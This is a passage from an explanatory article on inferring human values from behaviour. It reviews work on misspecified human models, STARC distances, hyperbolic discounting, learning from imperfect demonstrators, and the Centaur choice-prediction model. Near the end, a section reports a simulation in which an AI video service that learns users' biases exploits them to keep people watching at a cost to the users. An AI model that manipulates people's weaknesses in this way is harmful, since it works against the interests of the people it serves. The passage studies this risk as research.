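Hong and colleagues don't expect to find such people in practice. The quirk would have to affect exactly the actions in the data, and even a person with that quirk would rarely produce that data, because settings just outside the sliver have no extra appeal.

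### When the errors stay in proportion

Their main theorem rules out such quirks by requiring behaviour to change smoothly as the reward changes. It then gives a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × weighted divergence

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For a given action in a given situation, the graph of the logarithm of the action's probability against θ must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The graph therefore has only one peak, and at a distance d from the peak it is lower by at least (c/2) × d².

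With plenty of data, the limit follows from two facts. First, the person's real policy predicts their actions at least as well on average as any model, and the divergence is the amount by which the human model falls short of that policy at the real θ. Changing θ can therefore improve the model's fit by at most the divergence. Second, the model fits best at the inferred θ, and log-concavity makes its fit at the real θ worse by at least (c/2) times the squared error. So (c/2) times the squared error can't exceed the divergence.

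We can check this on the earlier example of a person with a discount factor of 0.5, who is indifferent between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 4 after three. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.55 infers a θ of 3.31 instead of 4, a squared error of 0.48. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1, and θ is between 1 and 4, the theorem's limit on this error is 0.50.

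The limit is almost exact here, but the example also shows that an error proportional to the divergence can be large. At the real θ, the learner's model predicts that the person will take the later reward 53 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50. This divergence of 0.0017 leads to an error of 17 per cent in θ, because c is only 0.0067 and the theorem multiplies the divergence by 300. In general, c is small when a change in the reward has little effect on behaviour. If θ had no upper limit, c would be zero and the theorem would not apply, because someone who already takes the better option almost every time hardly changes their behaviour when that option improves.

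Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. They found a three-by-three grid where even a perfectly sensible person violates this condition. From the centre square, going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not if θ is in between. When a learner sees the person go up, θ could be in either range, and a small error in the learner's human model could make it choose the wrong one. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on their limit in such a case could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing it.

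They also calculate how much divergence particular biases can cause. For myopia, where the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃,

weighted divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃) × (1 − γ*))

A similar formula applies to people who are wrong about how their environment works. The largest difference between the believed and the actual probabilities of what happens next replaces the difference in discount factors, and the denominator becomes (1 − γ)².

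Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be far too high to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit on the divergence is 500. By comparison, a model that predicts a probability of 88 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent has a divergence of only 0.43.

### The tests

The errors in the experiments were much smaller than these limits. In the mazes with a reward of 1 nearby and 3 farther away, moves went wrong 30 per cent of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the learner's model of them included neither flaw. In every maze, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence. Hong and colleagues got similar results in the Lunar Lander game with simulated players who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play.

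Their test with ten human players is harder to interpret. They gradually mixed more of the imitated human behaviour into the learner's model until it was the same network that produced the demonstrations, so the error was bound to be small by the end. The steady fall in error before then, without sudden jumps, is more informative. But researchers improving a human model in practice don't know which changes will make it more accurate, and may correct one bias while making another worse. The test also pooled all ten people into a single policy and had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad.

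### When are two reward functions close?

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by squared distance, because this distance can be large when two people want the same things and tiny when they want opposite things. Suppose people choose between cake, soup and salad. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three dishes represent the same preferences as rewards of 10, 20 and 30, but the squared distance between them is 1,245. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 represent the opposite preferences to rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, but the squared distance is only 0.0008.

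They use a STARC distance instead, a measure that they and several colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares how two reward functions rank policies in a given environment, and takes three steps to calculate:

1. Remove whatever makes no difference to the ranking. This includes potential shaping, which changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ by γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. It also includes moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, as in the earlier example of the beach and the forest. Among all the reward functions that differ only in these ways, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
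2. Rescale the result so that its squares add up to 1, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Take half of the ordinary distance between the two results.

The lunch example has only one state, so potential shaping adds the same amount to every dish. The first step therefore subtracts the average.

| Cake | Soup | Salad | After steps 1 and 2 | STARC distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0 |
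| 10 | 20 | 30 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.71, 0.71, 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1 |

A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in exactly the opposite order. An error of 0.5 is as large as concluding that the person doesn't care what they eat. In the environment where researchers measure the distance, a small value guarantees that acting on the wrong reward function does little harm even in the worst case, and a large value means that it could do a lot.

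Skalse and Abate call a human model ε-robust to a particular mistake if a learner that makes this mistake, given unlimited data, always infers a reward function within a distance ε of the person's real one, whatever that is. The learner must also get within ε when the model is correct, and the person's behaviour must always be possible under the model.

### What the standard models tolerate

Before they used this distance, Skalse and Abate applied a stricter test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked when a learner with the wrong human model would still infer a reward function with exactly the same best policies, or the same ranking of all policies, as the real one.

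Skalse and Abate tested optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a third common model, maximum causal entropy. In this model, a person maximises their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices as random as possible at every step, so they avoid plans that a single slip would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster journey with several changes, because they might miss a connection.

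| Human model | When the learner still gets the best policies right | When it still gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only beta is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple rule | Only the size of the bonus is wrong |

The result for Boltzmann rationality is encouraging because a person's mistakes don't need to follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as the best action is always the most likely one. But systematic biases often break this condition. For example, the naive hyperbolic discounter who sets out for a large reward and stops at a small one takes the wrong action most of the time.

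None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the learner's model of the environment. When Skalse and Abate repeated their analysis with the STARC distance, they found that an almost correct discount factor does not guarantee an almost correct ranking. They had earlier written that it presumably would, because the first result looked like a consequence of the strict test.

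### How a tiny mistake can have a large effect

The proof for the discount factor uses something like a loan. Suppose a person can go home directly or stop at a shop on the way. The loan adds 90 to the reward for reaching the shop and subtracts 100 from the reward for the next step, from the shop to home. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 when they set out, so it exactly cancels the gain. They will behave the same way with or without the loan, so no amount of observation can show which reward function they have.

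At a discount factor of 0.91, the later loss counts as 91, so the loan makes the route past the shop worse by 1. A loan a thousand times larger makes it worse by 1,000. A learner that assumes 0.91 would need to rank the two routes differently depending on whether the loan was there, but it gets the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

Making the loan large enough in each direction produces two reward functions that can't be told apart from the person's behaviour but that rank policies in nearly opposite orders at a discount factor of 0.91. Their STARC distance is close to 1, so whatever the learner infers must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them. Measuring the error at the person's own discount factor doesn't help, because the learner then can't rule out a loan of 91 with a repayment of 100, which is worth 0 at 0.91 but 1 to the person.

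Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing happens in any environment where actions make a difference, and for any human model that ignores potential shaping, which includes all three standard models. This matters in practice because researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

A wrong model of the environment causes the same kind of problem. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these moves and −1 for the mirror-image moves to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, so the person behaves identically. On a dry floor nobody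 moves diagonally, so the person would go right under the first reward function and left under the second. A learner that wrongly believes the floor is dry cannot tell the two reward functions apart from the person's behaviour on the slippery floor.

They also consider a human model whose predictions are always close to the person's real behaviour, but they don't specify the remaining error. Any continuous model, meaning one where small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, can still lead to the opposite of the right answer. If beta is 1, someone with rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for the three dishes chooses almost at random, and so does someone with those rewards in reverse. Their probabilities of choosing any given dish differ by less than one percentage point, so a very small error could make a learner confuse them.

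Rewards of 5, 5.01 and 5.02 produce the same near-random behaviour as rewards close to zero, so excluding reward functions that are close to zero is not enough. Requiring a minimum difference between the dishes' rewards would help more, but it amounts to assuming that the person has clear preferences.

### Why one result is hopeful and the other is not

In the discount example, an error in the discount factor has a smooth effect. A learner that assumes a discount factor of γ̃ infers

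θ = 1 / γ̃²

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred θ |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 4.00 |
| 0.51 | 3.84 |
| 0.55 | 3.31 |
| 0.60 | 2.78 |
| 0.90 | 1.23 |

We would expect this pattern from Hong and colleagues' theorem. The pattern depends on knowing that the later route has only one reward, at the end. If any reward function is possible, the person might instead receive 1,000 after two steps on that route and lose 1,996 after three. At a discount factor of 0.5, the later route is worth 250 minus 249.5, so the person is still indifferent. At 0.51, it is worth about −4.7, compared with 0.51 for the early reward. A learner that assumes 0.51 would conclude from the even split that the two routes are equally good, even though the real rewards make the later route much worse at that discount factor.

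Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the data best. They call this assumption strong, but made it to separate the effects of a wrong human model from those of ambiguous data. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption fails in most real cases. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that behaviour never identifies a single reward function, whichever human model the learner uses, and that the remaining candidates can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving it unclear how often strong log-concavity holds.

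| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Those with a few unknown parameters | All of them, unless there is reason to exclude some |
| Does the data single out one answer? | Yes, by assumption | No |
| Error in the values | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank |
| What the result covers | The average over possible data sets | The worst possible reward function, with unlimited data |

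The last row matters because, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a single bad case is enough for a model to fail their test, even if the model works for most reward functions. The bad cases also become more extreme as the mistake gets smaller. When the discount factor is wrong by 0.01, a loan must have a repayment of 100 to change the value of a route by 1. When it is wrong by 0.001, the repayment must be 1,000. Similarly, if only 1 per cent of moves on the slippery floor went diagonally, the second reward function would have to give 199 for a diagonal move instead of 2.

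So a small mistake is dangerous only if a person's choices depend on small differences between large amounts. This seems unlikely for someone looking for the exit of a maze, but more plausible in ordinary life. Studying, saving and exercise all involve a large sacrifice now for a large benefit later, and whether they are worthwhile can easily depend on the discount factor.

Knowing something about the reward function can remove the problem. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm. Skalse and Abate suggest that a guarantee might also hold with high probability if people's reward functions are usually simple and the learner prefers simple ones. But the real reward function has to be in the set the learner considers, and observing behaviour can't confirm that it is.

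A system is also safer if it stays in the environment where it observed the person and plans with the same wrong discount factor it used to infer their values, because the two errors then cancel. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the action the system calculates to be best is the one the person takes most often, which is also the best action under the person's own discount factor. In a new environment, the errors no longer cancel.

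### People who change their minds

All these results assume that people discount exponentially, meaning each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a learner may then be unable to work out the person's best policy even if its human model is exactly right.

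They give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30, and going home 0. The person divides a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, they value the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. Once they are at the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

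Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. With any other kind, the meaning of "the best policy" is unclear, because the person's plan on the way to the gym conflicts with their choice on arrival. A learner has to decide whether the plan or the choice represents what the person wants.

Even if it uses the original plan to infer what this person values, it can't distinguish them from someone who gets a reward of 1 from signing up, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. If both make a fresh plan at every step without foreseeing a change of mind, both value buying the membership at 1 and exercising at −1, so they behave identically, even though only the first person originally planned to exercise.

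With exponential discounting, this confusion could not arise, because the choice at the gym would also show what the person had planned beforehand.

### Guarantees for imperfect demonstrators

Two papers from 2026 prove that a learner can get useful results from people who make mistakes, as long as it has other information about them.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tries to make inferred rewards usable in new environments by letting the learner choose where the person demonstrates a task. This reduces ambiguity about the reward function, because one that fits the person's behaviour on a slippery floor may not fit their behaviour on a dry one. Choosing the most informative environments matched the quality of other methods with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations.

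Their main results assume a correct human model, but an appendix allows for some error. Suppose the person behaves as if they had a slightly different reward function from their real one. With enough data, the learner's loss in each of the available environments is at most proportional to the person's worst loss from behaving this way, and more demonstrations cannot remove it. If the only error is in how random the learner thinks people are, the limit on the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error from 10 to 20 per cent quadruples the limit.

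This supports Hong and colleagues' optimism and relies on similar assumptions. It assumes that the reward function has a known form with a limited number of unknown parameters, and that the same slightly wrong reward function explains the person's behaviour in every environment. A driver who overlooks ice would not meet the second assumption if they seemed to like ice on some roads and to be indifferent to it on others.

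Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model how people make decisions. They need only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. If someone collects nearly all the available reward and never goes near a certain square, the learner can reject every reward function that makes that square very valuable. It keeps the reward functions that are compatible with every demonstrator's behaviour.

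Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set, and none needs to be nearly optimal as long as together they cover enough different behaviour. Two people who are equally good at different tasks can both contribute, whereas a method that learns by ranking demonstrators from worse to better gets nothing from such a pair. Kim and colleagues also prove that two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and the other on ranking, can still make a substantial error in cases where the possible error of their own method is arbitrarily small.

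The set never shrinks to a single answer. It always includes the reward function that gives the same reward everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal under it, so the learner needs another rule to choose a useful candidate. If a limit is too low, the learner may also reject the real reward function, and if it is too high, too many wrong ones remain. Setting the limits therefore requires knowing roughly how far each person's behaviour is from the best possible, which Armstrong and Mindermann argued cannot be learned from behaviour.

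## Where could the missing assumptions come from?

Behaviour can't show how far people fall short of what they want, so that information must come from elsewhere. Possible sources include people's own judgements about mistakes, psychologists' models of particular biases, more cautious assumptions about the person, and large AI models trained on human choices. Any source has to rule out the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, in which the person wants nothing, never makes a mistake, or always does what they least want. It also has to rule out the sign flip, which reverses both a person's values and their way of pursuing them.

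### What people count as a mistake

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers giving the learner a few labelled examples. The learner might be told that a particular case of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences someone's judgement, is a bias, or that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. It would form general categories of preference, belief and bias from these examples, then use those categories to sort the rest of a person's behaviour.

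A few labels contain far less information than this sorting requires, but they might let the learner use what people have already written about themselves in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without labels, all this text is just more behaviour, like the cake eater's remark that they shouldn't have had the cake. A learner that already had a rough idea of regret could treat that remark as evidence that the eater preferred something else.

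In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough for a learner to separate preferences from beliefs and biases. In his pessimistic scenario, the three are too entangled for examples to teach the learner to separate them. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses machinery for different purposes, as when moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. In the pessimistic scenario, the learner would sort behaviour correctly near its labelled examples but make large errors elsewhere, and more labels would only move those errors a little further from the examples.

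Neither more intelligence nor more reading would help in the pessimistic scenario. Armstrong gives the example of a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before inferring anything about human values from it, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had experienced and how war has changed since. Answering those questions takes a good understanding of people's beliefs and biases, which is what the learner is meant to acquire.

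People manage to interpret each other, so a learner might try to copy whatever part of the mind does this. But it would first have to distinguish that part from the rest of the brain, and the same two scenarios apply to this task. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which scenario is true, and he reports no experiment. Labels do rule out the degenerate explanations of the labelled choices, because a learner told that a particular choice was a mistake can't believe that the person never makes mistakes. In the pessimistic scenario, the learner could still explain all the other choices in a degenerate way.

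A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed using what people approve of as a second source of information. Someone might eat cake every day but approve of a robot that serves them salad. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference between what they do and what they approve of must come from bias. People seem to discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. But approval is also biased, for example by a wish to look good. The commenter expected the learner to still need some labels, though perhaps many fewer.

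Shah has suggested two ways to recognise a bias without a list of examples. People would be glad to lose the bias if it could be removed safely, and it appears when they are pursuing very different goals. One could check for the first sign by explaining the consequences of a choice to the person and asking whether they would still make it. Shah did not think this was a good solution, because when people say one thing and do another, their actions may reflect their values better.

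He was more interested in biases that recur. A learner could fit one planner to many tasks and then judge the planner by how simple a reward function it needs for a new task. In a new maze, a planner with the right bias needs only the locations of a few good and bad squares. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations both need a reward for whatever the person does on every square. The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it can't adjust when the person's goal moves.

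This test would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not the sign flip, since the negative of a simple reward function is just as simple. To tell the two apart, Shah proposed assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks. In his 2019 experiment, a shared planner recovered almost none of the real reward until the researchers added either a similar assumption or tasks with known rewards. He found the idea harder to apply to a whole human life, which isn't divided into separate tasks with separate goals.

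### Temptation and false beliefs

Psychologists have described some biases precisely enough for a learner to look for them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used formulas for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. They had in mind cases like someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

Their simulated diners choose between restaurants in a small town. A diner divides the value of a meal d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of discounting, and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The learner infers k together with the diner's preferences, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee temptation. It starts with a uniform prior on each of these, within set limits, and updates by Bayes' rule.

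With a model like this, a lapse can help a learner infer preferences. Suppose k is 1 and a doughnut is worth 10. A diner who doesn't foresee temptation sets out for a café six steps away, on a route that passes a doughnut shop four steps away. If a meal at the café is worth x, then x/7 must be more than 10/5, so x is more than 14. When the shop is one step away and the café three, the diner gives in, so x/4 must be less than 10/2 and x is less than 20. The meal is therefore worth between 14 and 20. If k were 0.5, the range would be about 13.3 to 16.7, so the learner has to consider preferences and discounting together.

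In one test, the learner's data showed a diner going to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, by a long route that avoided temptation. The learner estimated a 59 per cent probability that the diner preferred the café. A learner that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

The diner was fictional and could not confirm which conclusion was right, so Evans and colleagues compared the learner's inferences with people's. They showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is compatible with an even split, but many of these people clearly did not just count visits.

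In another experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the diner liked the café and knew the town, then rated explanations for a single trip. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing this evidence, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Their three most common types of explanation were also the learner's three most probable.

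The learner avoids the degenerate explanations because its designers left them out. Every diner it considers tends to choose what they value more, and only restaurants have value, so the learner can't assign a reward to each step the diner takes. The comparison with people suggests that this choice of planners matches how people sort behaviour in a familiar setting, but it doesn't show that the list of biases is complete. If a diner forgot where the café was, the learner would have to attribute the detour to noise, temptation, a false belief about opening hours, or an unusual taste.

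### Limited attention and limited foresight

More recent work has modelled other limits on human planning. The method of Banerjee and colleagues assumes that drivers attend only to the things worth thinking about. They define the value of attending to a set of objects as

value = expected reward from a plan that considers only those objects − number of objects

The probability that a driver attends to a set of objects rises exponentially with the set's value, but habits also make some objects easier to notice. Someone used to driving in North Dakota may look out for ice, while someone from southern California may overlook it. The learner tries to infer how strong these habits are.

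It did so for 1,000 simulated drivers in small grids, using 125 trips from each, though with less success for habits that had serious consequences. The researchers then simulated 215 drivers in ten real road scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Here the habits concerned how other vehicles were moving relative to the driver. The learner recovered them reliably from 80 short trips per driver, or 12 minutes of driving. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the drivers whose habits the learner inferred were all simulated.

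The learner knew the drivers' real rewards, so these results show only that it can measure a bias when it already knows what someone wants. The researchers propose inferring rewards and attention together as a next step, along with testing the method on human behaviour. They also want to let attention change during a trip, since each simulated driver decided what to notice at the start and never reconsidered.

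Kim and colleagues studied foresight on simulated roads using data from real people, and also inferred those people's rewards. They based their assumptions on earlier experiments, which found, for example, that people plan less far ahead under time pressure and stop considering a course of action when they see that it involves a large loss. The model mixed planners that looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead for pedestrians, and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead for drivers.

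The model predicted people's actions better than standard IRL, but this doesn't show that the inferred foresight is real. To find independent evidence, the researchers compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in how far they looked ahead, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task performance.

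The inferred rewards did sensibly separate what people wanted from what they did. The researchers divided the road-crossing task into ten kinds of situation, based on where the pedestrian was and how close the cars were. In all ten, the rewards favoured stepping forward over standing still, although people stood still more often in six of them. The model could therefore explain waiting as a way to cross safely, without assuming that people valued waiting itself. But the rewards inferred by standard IRL also favoured stepping forward in all ten. This suggests that the separation came from the assumption, shared by both methods, that people plan ahead, rather than from the new model of how far ahead they look.

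### Assuming less about the person

A learner that looks for the wrong bias can make serious errors, so another approach is to make weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. If the learner assumes only that this person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, it can identify their favourite genre but not how much they like the others.

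The learner can find the favourite simply by always assuming it is the genre the viewer chose last. Its total loss will then exceed the viewer's own by at most 1, on a scale where the best film is worth 1 and the worst 0.

The assumption excludes a person who always does what they least want, because their average loss would never shrink. It still allows a person who never makes a mistake, or one who wants nothing and so loses nothing whatever they choose.

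If the viewer is also Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the options approach the truth, the learner can recover the relative values of all the genres by counting how often the viewer chooses each one and taking logarithms of the frequencies. If the viewer learns fast enough, quadrupling the number of choices roughly halves the average error. The learner has to know the viewer's beta, and the viewer has to try every genre at least once. These are mathematical results, and the paper contains no test with real people.

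Uncertainty about the facts can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the relevant facts, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether to treat someone who may have a disease. If the doctor is choosing well and treats patients whenever the probability of disease is above 20 per cent, the doctor must consider a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment. If test results were always certain, the doctor would treat only the sick, whatever the trade-off, so an observer would learn nothing about the trade-off.

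The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can then identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. This improves on assuming optimality, but it can't remove the need for a link between decisions and preferences. For example, a doctor who followed the 20 per cent rule only because the hospital required it would reveal the hospital's trade-off rather than their own.

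### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

Dynamic discrete choice is a branch of economics that infers what people want, and sometimes what they believe, from a series of their decisions. Its practitioners are very explicit about how much they have to assume. In a problem with ten states and three actions, a person's behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in the rewards, the beliefs about what each action leads to, and the discount factor.

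Economists usually supply the missing assumptions in three ways. They assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which researchers can measure. They often take the discount factor as given. They also fix the reward for one action in every state, called the anchor, which leaves exactly 20 unknown rewards. In a study of serial fiction readers, for example, researchers assumed that a reader who abandons a story gets zero reward from then on. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they wanted to find out what happened next.

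Rawat and Rust point out that without the anchor, an analyst can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If someone chooses cake 73 per cent of the time and salad 27 per cent, cake gets a reward of −0.31 and salad −1.31. Under these rewards, every future state has a value of zero, so the person has no reason to plan. This is the greedy explanation with some randomness added. The anchor usually rules it out, but if the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the data perfectly.

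Economists can test a model by estimating it from the control group in a field experiment, then using it to predict how the treatment group will respond to a change, such as a new price. This is harder than predicting more of the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which it worked. A model with mistaken rewards may fail such a test, but passing only shows that the model predicts behaviour in both conditions.

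These methods also assume that people choose well given what they believe, so they have to attribute mistakes to false beliefs. This is sometimes plausible. One study of professional tennis concluded that players serve suboptimally because they misjudge their chances of winning points. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on people who can't find the best option, or on how to distinguish that failure from irrational beliefs.

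### Models trained to predict human choices

Perhaps researchers could avoid choosing a theory by collecting enough data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in words and trained Llama 3.1, an existing large language model from Meta, only to predict what the participants did.

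Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 on people who were not in its training data, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models and 0.58 for the original Llama. This roughly corresponds to giving each person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent instead of 57 or 56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a game that had two in the training data.

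Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur was less human-like when it had to make choices itself. Predicting someone's next choice is easier than generating a series of choices, because the person's previous choices are a strong clue to the next one. A model that predicts the same choice as last time will usually be right about someone who rarely switches, but it may never switch when it makes the choices itself.

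In one of their tests, an option paid out 80 per cent of the time for 50 rounds, then only 20 per cent. Centaur predicted another player's choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well to the change when it played the game itself, and in some runs never adapted. The other player was a simple simulated learner, so this test didn't compare Centaur directly with people. A second test did, using a game in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find out. Centaur's own play did not reproduce this effect, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game, using a different measure. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

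Some later work is more favourable. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, though it recommends continual checks against real people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments in which Centaur replaced the human participants. The researchers then tested these theories in ten further experiments with people, and some carried over. A theory of this kind might be more useful than Centaur for inferring values, because people can read it and see what it treats as a mistake. But the researchers judged the theories by how well they predicted choices, not by whether they identified mistakes correctly.

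Others object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and would probably do as well with any data with statistical regularities, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a game in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture without any explicit mechanism for planning.

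The outcome of this argument matters little for inferring values, because even a perfect version of Centaur would only provide the policy that the learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof starts with. In the planning game, psychologists can call repetition the worse strategy only because they assume that the players want to win.

Centaur's training data may be more useful than its predictions. In many psychology experiments, researchers tell participants what will earn them points or money, so a learner could treat the experiments as tasks with known rewards and measure how people fall short. It would have to assume that the participants cared about the rewards, and that their mistakes in a ten-minute game resemble their mistakes in choosing a career or a pension. Language models have also learned from a vast amount of human writing, and Armstrong hoped that a few labels would make it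 possible to infer values from such material. Centaur's results don't test that hope, because it was fine-tuned only to predict people's choices.

### Could a system exploit what it learns?

A system that has learned people's biases could use those biases against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that learning people's biases is more dangerous than learning their values, because a system that has learned only someone's values has to offer them something worthwhile to influence them, while one that has learned only their biases has to exploit them.

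They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The user watches to the end with probability

exp(−D − E)

where D measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and E how far it is from their weaknesses. The value of the video to the user is 10 − 100 × D, compared with zero for doing something else. Only preferences count towards this value, so a gripping video can easily be a waste of time.

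A service that had full information about the user and was designed to get them to finish the video did so about 77 per cent of the time, and the user lost about 2.4 per video. A service that chose whatever the user would most prefer got them to finish it only 46 per cent of the time, but the user gained about 3. Among the services designed to keep the user watching, one that started with information only about preferences did the least harm, and one that started with information only about weaknesses did much more. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour.

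Their own simulation suggests that, in the long run, a service's goal determined whether it harmed the user. All the services designed to keep the user watching converged on the same loss of about 2.4 as they gathered data, including one that started with no knowledge of the user. Withholding information about the user's biases only delayed the harm, because such a service could learn them from which videos kept the user watching. The helpful service had access to the same information and did no harm.

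It is also unclear how a system could learn values directly. Gorman and Armstrong agree that this requires normative assumptions, and that a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. If a system learns what someone wants and then observes what they do, it will learn about their biases from the difference. Conversely, a system with no model of biases might wrongly infer that people love cliffhangers and recommend them.

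The objection is stronger for systems still in development. Developers will probably have to try some assumptions, see what the system infers, and correct the assumptions. Until they finish, the system may model people's weaknesses accurately but their values poorly. This is a reason to limit what such a system can do until its developers have checked its account of people's values. Keeping knowledge of biases away from AI systems altogether looks much less practical, since Centaur is already public.

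### The proposals compared

| Source of the assumption | What it assumes | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled mistakes (Armstrong) | A learner can generalise from a few examples as people would | Argument only | The categories may fail beyond the examples |
| Biases that recur across goals (Shah) | One planner serves many tasks, and people are closer to rational than anti-rational | Simulated mazes | A life doesn't divide neatly into tasks |
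| Temptation and false beliefs (Evans and colleagues) | The person's biases are on a short list | Broad agreement with people's judgements of simulated diners | Biases that are not on the list |
| Limited attention (Banerjee and colleagues) | The learner knows the rewards and the possible habits | 1,215 simulated drivers | No inference of values and no human choices |
| Limited foresight (Kim and colleagues) | People pursue the same rewards however far they look ahead | 99 people on simulated roads | Better predictions, but similar rewards |
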